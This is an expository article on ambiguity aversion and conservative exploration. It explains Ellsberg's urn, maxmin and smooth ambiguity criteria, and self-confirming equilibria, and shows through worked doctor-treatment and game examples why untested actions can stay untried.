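# Ambiguity aversion and conservative exploration in learning agents

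## Choosing between tested and untested actions

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for actions with known outcome probabilities over actions with unknown ones. Economists and philosophers have studied it since the early 1960s, mostly with bets on urns of coloured balls. It matters for learning because an agent, whether a person or a program, learns an action's probabilities mainly by taking that action. An ambiguity-averse agent therefore tends to repeat what it has already done and explores conservatively, trying new actions seldom, late or only under safeguards. Designers of machine learning systems sometimes deliberately build in this caution, for instance when a failed trial could damage a robot or an update could spoil a model that already works.

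A doctor choosing between two treatments for the same complaint illustrates the problem. Treatment A has a long record and works for half of all patients. Treatment B is new, and on the evidence so far it works for either 30% or 80% of patients. A is a tested action, meaning the agent has taken it often enough to know its payoff distribution, while B is untested. Whether the agent should choose A or B depends on how it handles B's two possible success rates, and decision theorists disagree about how it should do so.

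### Ellsberg's urn

The disagreement goes back to a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. His paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes situations in which reasonable people do not act as if they had a probability for every event, and do not wish to. In his best-known case, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each of four bets pays the same prize if it wins.

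| Bet on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| red | 1/3 |
| black | somewhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| red or yellow | somewhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 |

People commonly bet on red when the alternative is black, and on "black or yellow" when the alternative is "red or yellow". Both times, they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know.

No single probability of drawing black is consistent with both choices. Let b be the probability a person assigns to black. Choosing red over black makes sense only if b is below 1/3. The bet on "red or yellow" wins unless the ball is black, so its chance of winning is 1 − b. Preferring a known 2/3 chance to that bet makes sense only if 1 − b is below 2/3, which means b is above 1/3. The contradiction does not depend on how much the person values the prize or dislikes gambling, because all four bets pay the same amount.

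*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) uses a distinction Hansen and Marinacci proposed in 2016 between three kinds of uncertainty, all of which the urn can illustrate. *Risk* is uncertainty about the outcome under one fully specified probability model, as with the bet on red. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty about which model in a given set is correct, assuming that one of them is. The urn may hold any number of black balls from 0 to 60, and each number is a model. *Misspecification* is the possibility that the correct model is outside the set, for example because the person drawing the ball can feel a difference between the colours.

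Treatment A involves only risk, while treatment B also involves ambiguity and possibly misspecification. An agent that thinks B's success rate must be either 0.3 or 0.8 expects the observed rate to settle near one of them over many trials. If it settled at 0.6 instead, both of the agent's models would be wrong. Formenti distinguishes ambiguity from misspecification by whether the agent trusts that enough evidence would lead it to one of its models. The agent has this trust under ambiguity but not under misspecification.

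### Bandits, regret and traps

Ellsberg's bettor makes a single choice and learns nothing from it. The standard setting for studying learning is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The agent chooses repeatedly among several actions and sees only the payoff of the action it took, so trying one action never reduces its ambiguity about another. Exploration means taking an action partly to learn from its outcome.

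Researchers usually measure what an agent loses while learning as regret, which is the reward that the best policy (rule for choosing actions) for the true environment would have earned, minus the reward the agent earned. Suppose that B actually works 80% of the time. The best policy takes B in every round, and an agent that takes A for 100 rounds has an expected regret of 30 successes. If B works only 30% of the time, the best policy takes A, and trying B once adds an expected regret of 0.2 successes. The regret from never trying B can be many times the regret from trying it once, and it grows with the number of rounds.

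This calculation applies only if a failure uses up a single round. Some environments contain irreversible traps, which are outcomes after which high reward is no longer possible. If a failure of B wrecked the agent's only machine, a single trial would end all later reward with probability 0.7 under the bad model and 0.2 under the good one. Low regret is hard to achieve in such an environment because the benchmark policy, which is the best policy for the true environment, avoids the trap, while the agent may be able to discover it only by falling into it.

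Exploration has no value in a single round because there is no later choice to improve. The single round is still useful because it shows how each decision rule treats ambiguity without the effects of learning.

### Expected utility, maxmin and the smooth criterion

A success has utility 1 and a failure has utility 0. U(a, m) is the expected utility of action a if model m is correct. Action A has an expected utility of 0.5 under both models, while action B has 0.3 under the bad model and 0.8 under the good one. μ(m) is the weight the agent gives to model m in its belief.

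**Expected utility.** The score of an action is its average over the models:

EU(a) = Σ μ(m) · U(a, m)

With equal weights, B scores ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.55, and the agent takes B. The case for this rule rests on a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. A person whose preferences obey his axioms chooses as if they held a single probability distribution and maximised the average of one utility function. Only the weighted average affects the choice, so an agent that gives equal weight to 0.3 and 0.8 treats B exactly as it would treat a coin known to succeed 55% of the time. The agent prefers B as long as the model that gives it a 0.8 chance of success has a weight above 0.4.

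**Maxmin expected utility.** The score of an action is its lowest expected utility over a set M of plausible models, and the agent takes the action with the highest score:

MEU(a) = min over m in M of U(a, m)

The agent takes A because A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.3. B's score depends only on the bad model, so the agent would still take A if B's success rate were 0.99 under the good model. It would switch to B if the rate under the bad model were 0.51.

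Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule in *Maxmin expected utility* (1989). They kept most of the classical conditions but weakened independence, which requires that a preference for one action over another survive when the agent mixes both, in the same proportion, with any third action. They require this only when the third action pays the same in every state of the world. This weaker condition fits the urn example. Mixing a bet on black with a bet on yellow cancels the ambiguity of both, so the mixture can be worth more than the separate bets suggest, while mixing either bet with a constant payment cancels no ambiguity.

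The size of the set M reflects both how little the decision maker knows and how cautiously the decision maker treats that ignorance, as Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025) explain in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*. M is therefore not simply the set of models that the data have not ruled out. Someone who refuses B may think a rate of 0.3 is a real possibility, or may think it far-fetched and include it for safety, and an observer cannot tell which from the choice alone. The paper also shows that distributionally robust optimisation, a worst-case method in machine learning, has the same structure, since it trains a model against the least favourable data distribution in a chosen set.

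**The smooth ambiguity criterion.** Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that keeps knowledge and caution apart. The agent holds a belief μ over the models, as under expected utility, but passes each model's expected utility through an increasing function φ before averaging:

S(a) = Σ μ(m) · φ(U(a, m))

If φ is linear, the agent ranks actions by expected utility. If φ is concave, a shortfall on the bad model outweighs an equal gain on the good one, so spread across models lowers an action's value. The set of models contains those the agent thinks relevant given its information, μ describes how likely it thinks each one is, and the curvature of φ describes its attitude to ambiguity. Two agents can agree about all the evidence on B and still choose differently because one has a more curved φ.

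A convenient choice is φ(u) = −e^(−λu), where λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the aversion and the limit at λ = 0 is expected utility. With equal weights, the agent prefers B to A as long as

½ (e^(−0.3λ) + e^(−0.8λ)) < e^(−0.5λ)

The scores of A and B are equal at λ ≈ 1.64. For small λ, B's score is approximately its mean minus λ/2 times its variance across the models, or 0.55 − 0.031λ, which equals A's score of 0.5 at λ ≈ 1.6. The table converts B's exact score into the success rate of a tested action that the agent would value equally.

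| λ | Tested success rate equal in value to B | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected utility) | 0.55 | B |
| 1 | 0.52 | B |
| 1.64 | 0.50 | indifferent |
| 5 | 0.42 | A |
| 20 | 0.33 | A |
| limit as λ grows (maxmin) | 0.30 | A |

The last row illustrates a general result. Klibanoff and colleagues describe maxmin as the limiting case of their rule with infinite ambiguity aversion. In this limit, μ matters only for which models have nonzero weight. A bad model with a weight of 0.001 counts as much as one with a weight of 0.5, although the low-weight model would barely affect the choices of an agent with a moderate λ.

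Later work on the smooth rule has also examined what the models represent. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, gave axioms for a version in which the decision maker believes that data could reveal the true model. This fits the example, where enough trials of B would distinguish 0.3 from 0.8. Ambiguity then becomes something the agent believes it can resolve by learning.

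### Whether ambiguity aversion is rational

Savage's defenders object that the usual choices on the urn violate the sure-thing principle, which almost everyone accepts when they see it stated. It holds that a preference between two actions should not depend on events in which both have the same outcome. The bets on red and on black both lose if the ball is yellow. If both are changed to win on yellow, they become bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". The two bets still have the same outcome on yellow, so a person who preferred red to black should now prefer "red or yellow", but most people switch to "black or yellow".

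The reply is that adding yellow affects the two bets differently for an ambiguity-averse person. The number of winning balls becomes known for the bet on black and unknown for the bet on red. Someone who cares about knowing the odds therefore has a reason to switch, which the principle simply excludes.

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, answered Ellsberg in 1961 with a different argument, that a bettor can avoid the ambiguity without reducing the chance of winning. The bettor can toss a fair coin and bet on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Whatever the urn contains, this wins with a probability of 1/3, the same as a bet on red. If red won even slightly less often, the coin toss would give better odds, and an aversion to unknown odds would not justify betting on red.

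Raiffa's coin toss requires two ambiguous actions that offset each other, but in the choice between A and B, only B is ambiguous. If the agent takes A with probability q and B otherwise, its worst-case success rate is 0.3 + 0.2q, which is highest when it always takes A. The toss would help if there were also an untested action C that works 80% of the time if B is poor and 30% of the time if B is good. Tossing between B and C would then succeed with probability 0.55 on either model, so a maxmin agent that can commit to the toss would give up A. Untested actions do not usually come in such matched pairs, so the hedging argument, though strong for urns, is weak for new treatments.

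The case for ambiguity aversion begins with the difficulty of justifying the weights. Formenti reports an argument by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler that in many serious decisions neither observed frequencies nor a real symmetry supports one prior (the belief held before the evidence comes in). Giving every possibility equal weight does not help, because it treats ignorance as evidence of balance. In the example, an expected-utility agent that puts a weight of 0.5 on the good model scores B at 0.55 and takes it. With a weight of 0.3, it scores B at 0.45 and takes A. If the evidence does not favour one weight over the other, the agent's confident choice depends on a number it made up. Savage's axioms guarantee that its choices will be consistent with that number, but give no reason to think the number is right.

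This is a good argument for keeping a set of models, but it does not by itself justify judging actions by the worst one. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* separates these questions by applying two standards to one set of priors. Choosing f over g is "objectively" rational if f does at least as well as g on every prior. It is "subjectively" rational if the lowest expected utility of f is at least as high as the lowest expected utility of g. In the example, neither action is objectively rational over the other, because A is better on the bad model and B is better on the good one. The agent prefers A only when it has to choose anyway and uses the worst case as its tie-breaker. An agent with the same evidence and a more optimistic tie-breaker could choose B without contradicting any fact. Maxmin therefore needs a further justification, such as high stakes or traps. Formenti similarly defends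 the usual urn choices as reasonable at least when the stakes are high enough.

### What people choose

One way to test whether a pattern of choice is reasonable is to see if people keep to it after thinking it through. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, presented Raiffa's argument to people in a laboratory. One urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and another held 100 green or yellow balls in unknown proportion. Each participant made a single bet, on white, green or yellow. A bet on white wins 49% of the time, and no single probability for green can justify it, because the chances of green and yellow add up to 100% and so at least one of them must be 50% or more. In some groups participants could also let a coin toss choose between green and yellow, which wins exactly half the time and so beats white whatever the second urn contains. Some groups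 first watched short videos, one explaining why the coin gives an even chance and the other pointing out that once the coin has landed, nobody can state the chance of winning.

Among people without the coin option, 45% bet on white without seeing a video and 58% did after seeing both. Among people with the option, the share fell from 37% to 23%. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that explanation makes people more ambiguity averse where that is coherent and less likely to make the same bet where it is a mistake. The evidence for the increase is weak, because the rise from 45% to 58% could be chance (p = 0.142) and only 27% of people without the coin option bet on white after seeing just the hedging video. The gap between 58% and 23% is clear (p < 0.001), though the researchers chose that comparison after seeing the data. No standard theory of ambiguity aversion allows the bet that the 23% made,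 so at least some of what experimenters record as ambiguity aversion is confusion.

Estimates of ambiguity aversion have fallen below what Ellsberg's urn problem suggests. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve used a smaller urn, with ten red balls and twenty of unknown colour, to locate the point at which people become indifferent between a risky and an ambiguous bet. They found that ambiguity aversion was a secondary phenomenon in their data.

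In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the average by reanalysing an experiment that Ahn and colleagues published in 2014. In that experiment, 154 people each made 50 decisions about dividing money among three accounts. One account paid out with a probability of 1/3. The other two had unknown probabilities that added up to 2/3, as black and yellow do in Ellsberg's urn. Among other tests, Dembo and colleagues fitted a rule that gives a weight α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best. At α = 0.5 the rule is expected utility with equal probabilities, and as α approaches 1 it approaches maxmin over every possible split between the unknown accounts. The best-fitting α was slightly above 0.5 on average and below 0.65 for nearly everyone, but participants differed greatly. This rule described 43% of them better than any rule with one fixed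 probability per account, while a rule with fixed probabilities described 45% better.

These values do not show that people reject maxmin, because lowering α can have the same effect on choices as shrinking the set of probabilities. An α of 0.55 produces the same choices as a strict maxmin rule in which each unknown probability lies between about 0.30 and 0.37. The data are evidence only against maxmin over every probability that the instructions allow. Ellsberg gave much the same account in 1961, writing that people do not expect the worst but act as if it were somewhat more likely than in their best estimate.

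A person with that much caution would still choose B. With a weight of 0.55 on the worst case, B scores 0.55 × 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.525, which is still above A, and A scores higher only when the weight exceeds 0.6. This comparison applies to a single choice. Participants in the 2014 experiment did not learn after each round which account had paid, so the experiment measured their attitude to unknown odds but not how much they would give up to learn the odds.

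## Why tested actions keep their advantage

Suppose the doctor has given treatment A to thousands of patients and has never given B. The records show that A succeeds 50% of the time but contain nothing about B, so success rates of 30% and 80% for B are as plausible as they were at the start. Treating another thousand patients with A will not change that. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015) proved in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* that this asymmetry favours the tested action, and that the advantage can only grow as the agent becomes more averse to ambiguity.

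The theorem concerns games, in which the unknown probabilities describe what other people do. Each role in the game, such as buyer or seller, has a large population of agents. In each round, agents play against new opponents drawn at random from other populations. An agent will almost certainly never meet the same opponent twice, so it has no reason to influence anyone's later behaviour and cares only about the current payoff. After each round it receives some feedback, often no more than its own payoff. In this setting, a model is a possible distribution of strategies in the opposing population. The doctor's problem is the simple case in which nature is the only opponent.

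A self-confirming equilibrium is a stable pattern of play in which every action in use is best given some belief of the agents who use it, and that belief includes only models that predict the feedback those agents actually receive. The beliefs may be wrong about anything the feedback does not reveal, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires them to be correct. Earlier versions assumed that agents maximise expected utility. Battigalli and colleagues let agents use the smooth ambiguity criterion instead, but do not model how they reach the equilibrium.

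### The chain of inequalities

Let a* be the action an agent keeps taking, m* the true model, and M(a*) the set of models that fit all the feedback from a*. If the agent can see its own payoffs, then

U(a*, m) = U(a*, m*) for every m in M(a*)

This holds because the models in M(a*) all assign the same frequency to each piece of feedback, and the feedback determines the payoff. They therefore give the same average payoff for a*, though they may give different average payoffs for every other action.

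To compare agents with different attitudes, it helps to express the smooth criterion in units of utility:

V_φ(a) = φ⁻¹( Σ μ(m) · φ(U(a, m)) )

V_φ(a) is the known expected utility that the agent would value as highly as action a. For the tested action, it equals U(a*, m*) whatever the shape of φ, because the action's expected utility has no spread across models for φ to penalise.

Now take two agents with the same belief μ, one with the function ψ and a more ambiguity-averse one with φ. More averse means that φ(u) = h(ψ(u)) for some increasing, concave function h. Because h is concave, the average of h over several values is at most h of their average (Jensen's inequality), and therefore V_φ(a) ≤ V_ψ(a) for every action. If a* is best for the less averse agent, then for any other action a

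V_φ(a*) = U(a*, m*) = V_ψ(a*) ≥ V_ψ(a) ≥ V_φ(a)

The two equalities hold because a* is tested. The first inequality holds because a* is best for the less averse agent, and the second follows from Jensen's inequality. Together, they show that a* is also best for the more averse agent under the same belief. That belief is still consistent with the feedback, which is the same for both agents. Therefore, every self-confirming equilibrium of the less averse population is also one of the more averse population.

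The argument extends to maxmin agents, because V_φ(a) is never below the lowest expected utility of a over M(a*). For agents that are averse to ambiguity and can see their payoffs, the sets of equilibria are nested:

Nash ⊆ expected utility ⊆ smooth ambiguity ⊆ maxmin

Nash equilibria belong to every set because an agent with correct beliefs faces no ambiguity, so its attitude to ambiguity has no effect.

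To illustrate this growth with the doctor's choice, let w be the weight the doctor gives to the model in which B works 80% of the time, and let φ(u) = −e^(−λu) as before. The table gives the largest w at which the doctor can keep using A permanently.

| λ | Largest weight on B's good model at which A persists |
|---|---|
| 0 (expected utility) | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.98 |
| maxmin | any weight below 1 |

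An expected-utility doctor can also get stuck with A if their initial belief about B is pessimistic enough. Ambiguity aversion widens the range of beliefs that keep a doctor on A. If B actually works 80% of the time, any doctor in that range is in a certainty trap, meaning that choosing A is best given the doctor's beliefs and consistent with all their evidence, but worse than an alternative they no longer try. The theorem shows which patterns can last, but it doesn't estimate how many agents end up in such traps. Good patterns remain possible at every level of aversion.

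A wider range of models can have the same effect as stronger aversion. Pozzi's *Certainty Crises, Ambiguity Aversion and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, based on thesis work at Bocconi University, holds attitudes fixed and varies how much ambiguity the players perceive. Players who consider more extreme possibilities are more likely to stay with past behaviour, even if their aversion is mild. With λ = 1 and equal weights, for instance, the doctor values B at 0.52 and switches to it. If the doctor instead thinks B's success rate could be 10% or 100%, the average is still 55%, but B's value falls to 0.45 and the doctor stays with A.

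### Stopping for 1 or playing for 4

In the doctor's case, a pessimistic belief is enough to keep the doctor choosing A. Battigalli and colleagues also give an example in which no belief would keep an expected-utility agent on the worse action, so ambiguity aversion alone creates the trap. Two players simultaneously decide whether to stop or continue, and a player who continues also chooses heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The payoffs of the player who wants to match are as follows.

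| Own move | Opponent stops | Opponent plays heads | Opponent plays tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| heads | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| tails | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Let p, q and r be the shares of opponents who play heads, play tails and stop. Heads pays 4p + 2r on average and tails pays 4q + 2r. Their mean is 2(p + q + r) = 2, so at least one of the two moves is worth 2 or more under any belief, and an ambiguity-neutral player never stops.

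An ambiguity-averse player may stop, because each move on its own could pay nothing. Suppose the player thinks it equally likely that all opponents play heads and that all of them play tails. Let φ(U) = U^(1/α), where α = 1 is expected utility and a larger α means more aversion. Heads and tails then have the same value:

(½ · 4^(1/α) + ½ · 0^(1/α))^α = 4 / 2^α

The value is 2 at α = 1, about 1.41 at α = 1.5, 1 at α = 2 and 0.5 at α = 3. Stopping yields 1, so it is a best choice under this belief when α is at least 2. When α is below 2, stopping is not a best choice under any belief, because the even split between the two extremes is the belief least favourable to continuing. Putting more weight on heads would raise the value of playing heads, and believing that the opponents are mixed would reduce the spread that the player dislikes.

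At α = 2 this trap holds only if the player gives "all heads" and "all tails" equal weight. If "all heads" gets a weight x of more than one half and "all tails" gets the rest, playing heads is worth 4x^α, and the player continues when that exceeds 1. With α = 3 the player still stops at values of x up to about 0.63, and with α = 10 up to about 0.87.

A player who stops gets no feedback that could correct the belief, because stopping pays 1 whatever the opponents do. A player who continues learns how common heads and tails are among the opponents. So if some players in one role continue, heads and tails must be equally common in the opposing population, or those players would all switch to the better side. As long as this condition holds, any share of players, from none to all, can stop in equilibrium once α reaches 2. Each player who stops loses at least 1 per round compared with playing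 the better of heads and tails.

The retreat to safer actions can also happen in stages. In another of the paper's examples, a player chooses between a fixed payment (anything between 1 and 1.5, here 1.25), a small matching game that pays 2 or 1, and a large one that pays 4 or 0. When opponents are evenly split, the small game is worth 1.5 on average and the large game 2. Players who stay in the small game learn that it is worth 1.5 but nothing about the large one. For φ(u) = −e^(−λu), the thresholds are as follows.

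| λ | Actions that can persist |
|---|---|
| below about 0.26 | the large game |
| about 0.26 to 2.44 | the large or the small game |
| above about 2.44 | the large game, the small game or the fixed payment |

Only players with strong aversion can stay with the fixed payment. Taking it gives them no information about either game, and the small game's worst outcome is only 0.25 below the payment.

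### Where the result stops holding

Tested actions keep their advantage because feedback depends on the action taken. If an agent sees its payoffs and can learn the same things about the environment whichever action it takes, it eventually learns the average payoff of every action. Battigalli and colleagues prove that in this case all the sets of equilibria shrink to the set of Nash equilibria. A doctor would be in this position if another hospital sent full reports on B, whichever treatment the doctor gave. In bandit problems, by contrast, the agent sees only the payoff of the action it takes. For cases in between, Formenti shows that making feedback more informative can remove self-confirming equilibria but never add any.

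The nesting can also fail if players do not observe their own payoffs. Battigalli and colleagues give the example of a player who wants to reduce an opponent's consumption but cannot observe it. If the player choosing between the fixed payment and the two matching games never learns what the games paid, the large game's average payoff remains unknown however long the player stays in it, so having been tried gives that game no advantage. A maxmin player takes the fixed payment, since 1.25 is more than the worst result of either game. An expected-utility player never takes it, because the better move in the large game is worth at least 2 under any belief. The two kinds of player then share no equilibria, whereas with observed payoffs one set of equilibria contains the other. Because this player receives no feedback, the feedback does not depend on the action taken, so that condition alone is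 not enough to restore the Nash equilibria.

Pozzi points out that people who care about others may not observe their own payoffs, because they may not see how their choices affected those others. Similarly, a doctor whose patients never return learns nothing about A's success rate by repeating it, so the argument for A's persistence does not apply.

The theorem also assumes that agents commit to a complete plan in advance. This matters because an ambiguity-averse agent may prefer a plan at the outset but want to abandon it halfway through, even after events it had expected. For agents who decide as they go, Battigalli and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for games in which each player moves at most once. They report a counterexample to this version for games in general, and only conjecture that a version holds for the distribution of outcomes.

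### The coin-flip objection

A player in the stopping game could seemingly escape the trap by tossing a fair coin to choose between heads and tails. The toss pays 2 on average whether the opponent stops, plays heads or plays tails, which is more than the 1 that stopping pays. Its value is the same under every model, so it carries no ambiguity. This is Raiffa's hedging argument again, in a game built so that two ambiguous actions offset each other exactly.

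Battigalli and colleagues accept the calculation. In their game with the fixed payment, a player who can let a random device choose gets at least 2 on average from the large game, and would take neither the small game nor the payment. They also show more generally that if payoffs are observed and agents can commit to any randomisation, ambiguity aversion does not affect which patterns of play can be self-confirming.

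Battigalli and colleagues reply that a coin toss alone does not provide this commitment. If the coin lands heads, the player must still decide whether to play heads. With α = 3 and an even split between the extremes, that move is worth 0.5 and stopping is still worth 1, so the player would rather ignore the coin. An expected-utility player does not have this problem, because a mixture can be best for such a player only if every action in it is also best on its own. An ambiguity-averse player needs a device that carries out the result without giving the player another choice. They argue that if such a device exists, the rules of the game should list using it as an available action.

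The reply works for a person holding a coin, who can always look at the result and reconsider, but not for an agent whose random draw directly triggers the action. For such an agent, the objection succeeds in both of these games, and the theorem's list of actions has to include the coin toss. The coin toss still gives a maxmin doctor no reason to leave A, because A and B do not offset each other.

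### Fear that every model is wrong

So far the agent has trusted its data about the tested action. Formenti's work, a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, asks what happens if agents also fear misspecification. For each model q that fits the feedback, Formenti's agent also considers every other distribution p, including distributions that contradict the feedback, and adds a penalty that grows with the distance between p and q. The value of action a relative to q is

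min over p of [ U(a, p) + κ · d(p, q) ]

where d is the distance and a lower κ means a greater fear of misspecification. If several models fit, the agent combines these values in a way that reflects its attitude to ambiguity.

A fear of this kind can also lower the value of the tested action, and in an example from Formenti it does so enough to change the player's choice. A player chooses between a risky move, which pays 1 if the opponent goes left and 0 if the opponent goes right, and a safe move that always pays ½. Players see their opponents' moves, and all opponents have always gone left. There is no ambiguity, since only one model fits the record. Let p be the share of opponents who go left in an alternative model, and let the penalty be κ(1 − p)². With κ = 1, the worst case is p = ½ and the risky move is worth ½ + ¼ = ¾, so the player keeps choosing it. With κ = 0.4, which represents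 greater fear, the worst case is p = 0 and the risky move is worth 0.4, so the player switches to the safe move. The original equilibrium disappears as fear increases, so the set of equilibria no longer grows with aversion.

The same game shows that a Nash equilibrium need not be self-confirming for players who fear misspecification. If half the opponents go left, both moves have an expected payoff of ½, so an expected-utility player is indifferent between them. With κ = 1, a player who fears misspecification values the risky move at only ¼ and the safe move still at ½. Both calculations take a few lines, so readers can check the counterexample without relying on the thesis's longer proofs.

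Battigalli and colleagues had already shown that their theorem also holds under some other worst-case rules. Under those rules, the agent can shift weight from one model to another but incurs a penalty, which may be proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The agent shifts weight only among models that fit the feedback, all of which give the tested action the same value. Formenti's agent also considers other models, so the value of a tested action can fall too.

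The original result holds again if players observe their payoffs and if, when evaluating an action relative to a model, they exclude any distribution that predicts different feedback from that action than the model does. No distribution a player still considers can then change the action's average payoff, so the worst-case calculation reduces to ordinary expected utility for each model. Formenti acknowledges that players then behave as if they no longer feared misspecification and disliked only ambiguity. The theorem therefore has not been recovered for an agent that really does doubt its models. For example, a doctor who suspects that future patients will differ from past ones has a reason to discount treatment A's long record, and may leave A for a treatment whose results depend less on who the patients are.

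### Bewley's inertia

In *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), the economist Truman Bewley assumes an attachment to the status quo, whereas Battigalli and colleagues derive it from what agents learn. The title refers to Frank Knight, who had distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty. Bewley's decision maker has a set of priors and prefers one action to another only if its expected utility is higher under every prior, so many pairs of actions cannot be ranked. Bewley separately assumes inertia, meaning that a person keeps the status quo unless some alternative is better under every prior.

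Inertia and maxmin lead to almost the same behaviour when the status quo is a tested action. An alternative beats its known payoff under every model, as inertia requires, exactly when the alternative's lowest expected payoff is higher. A maxmin agent switches under the same condition. The doctor who has always used A keeps it under either rule.

The two rules differ when the status quo is itself ambiguous, because inertia favors the current action even if the agent has learned nothing from taking it. Suppose a hospital has just made B its standard treatment, before anyone knows its success rate. A is better if B's rate is 30% but worse if it is 80%, so a doctor who follows Bewley stays with B, while a maxmin doctor goes back to A. If each doctor sees only the results of their own patients, the Bewley doctor learns B's success rate and changes to A if the rate is 30%. The maxmin doctor learns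 nothing about B, so if B's rate is 80%, the two doctors permanently choose different treatments. If nobody records the results, the Bewley doctor stays with B even if its rate is 30%.

Formenti mentions but does not develop an equilibrium concept that would reverse Bewley's burden of proof. An action would be stable only if it were at least as good as every alternative under all the models the agent takes seriously. A would fail this test because it is worse than B if B works 80% of the time. B would also fail while a 30% success rate remained possible, so the doctor would have no stable choice until someone had tried B often enough to learn how well it works.

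## How ambiguity aversion shortens experimentation

So far the doctor has judged each treatment by its effect on the next patient, but a doctor who expects to treat 100 patients can also consider what they could learn from early trials of B. Suppose the doctor gives B to the first 20 patients, receives their results together, and uses the better treatment for the other 80. Twenty results are almost always enough to tell which of B's two possible rates is correct. If the doctor concludes that the rate is 80% after 12 or more successes and 30% after fewer, the conclusion is wrong about 1% of the time when the true rate is 80% and about 0.5% of the time when it is 30%. The table gives the expected number of successes, ignoring these errors.

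| Plan | If B works for 30% | If B works for 80% | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for all 100 patients | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B for 20, then the better treatment | 46 | 80 | 63 |

An expected-utility doctor tries B, and would do so even if the weight on B's good model were only 0.12. With a single patient, the doctor would need a weight of 0.4.

A maxmin doctor refuses the trial because it yields 46 successes at worst, while A yields 50. A doctor who minimized the largest regret would choose the trial. Shortening the trial or lengthening the career doesn't change the maxmin doctor's decision. If B works for 30% of patients, each patient given B in the trial lowers the expected number of successes by 0.2, and the results only lead the doctor back to A. When n of N patients receive B in the trial, the worst case is 0.5N − 0.2n, which is always below 0.5N.

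The doctor's refusal depends on the information being useless in the worst case. Suppose the untested action C from the coin-toss example is also available, and that one of B and C works for 80% of patients and the other for 30%. The doctor can then learn which of the two to use from twenty trials of B, and the plan yields 80 successes if B is good and 6 + 64 = 70 if B is poor. Both numbers are above 50, so the maxmin doctor runs the trial.

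### Updating a set of models

These calculations assume that the doctor drops whichever model the 20 results contradict. A doctor with a single belief μ does this gradually through Bayes' rule, which multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the result, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

μ(m | result) = μ(m) · P(result | m) / Σ μ(m′) · P(result | m′)

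An agent with the smooth criterion can use this rule unchanged, because its caution comes from φ, not μ. A maxmin agent has no single μ to update, so the usual approach is to give it a set of priors and apply Bayes' rule to each separately. If a doctor puts the weight on B's good model between 0.2 and 0.6, one success would move this range to 0.4–0.8, and one failure would move it to 0.07–0.3. Eight successes in ten trials would move it to 0.98–0.997, leaving almost no ambiguity.

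The width of the starting range determines whether a maxmin doctor explores. A doctor with the range 0.2–0.6 would choose A for a single patient, since B scores only 0.4 at the lowest weight. Over 100 patients, this doctor tries B, because the trial plan is worth 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 46 = 52.8 even at that weight. A doctor who allows every weight from 0 to 1 can never learn from Bayes' rule alone. A prior that gives the good model zero weight still does so after any number of successes, so B's worst case stays at 0.3. This doctor needs another rule to discard priors that the data make implausible.

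In *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity*, Zimper and Ma point out that ambiguity about a single urn vanishes with enough draws in the earlier models of Marinacci (2002) and of Epstein and Schneider (2007). In a 2015 experiment, however, Nicholls and colleagues found violations of the sure-thing principle that did not vanish. To allow for this, Zimper and Ma update only the priors that pass a plausibility test, and a looser test leaves more ambiguity.

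### Plans that the agent later abandons

New information can make an ambiguity-averse agent abandon a plan that already accounted for it, a difficulty that expected-utility agents do not have. Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, and announces whether it is yellow. The agent wins if it is, and otherwise bets on red or black. Before the announcement, a maxmin agent plans to bet on black, because that plan wins if the ball is black or yellow, which has a known probability of 2/3. Planning to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow, which might have a probability of only 1/3. Once the agent hears that the ball is not yellow, it switches to red, because red now wins with a probability of at least 1/3, while black might have no chance if the urn contains no black balls.

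Economists call such a plan dynamically inconsistent. Here the inconsistency arises because the announcement removes a hedge. An urn without black balls has 60 yellow ones, so before the announcement a good chance of yellow makes up for a poor chance of black. Afterwards, only the poor chance of black remains. In *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, Epstein and Ji (2019) explain that such inconsistency arises more generally because a plan made at the start is evaluated under a single worst-case prior, while the worst cases after different events can come from different priors.

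One standard answer, recursive multiple priors, removes the inconsistency by enlarging the set of probability laws. The agent adds every law that combines the chances one prior gives to the first event with the chances another prior gives to what follows. In Ellsberg's urn, one such law takes the chance of yellow from an urn with no yellow balls, and the chance of red given "not yellow" from an urn with no black balls. Under this law the ball is certain to be red. The worst-case probability is now 0 for "black or yellow" and still 1/3 for "red or yellow", so the agent plans to bet on red from the start and keeps to that plan. However, the agent is then guarding against an urn that it knows to be impossible, since only 30 of the 90 balls are red. Epstein and Ji suggest that the enlarged set reflects both what the agent thinks possible and its reasoning backwards from later decisions.

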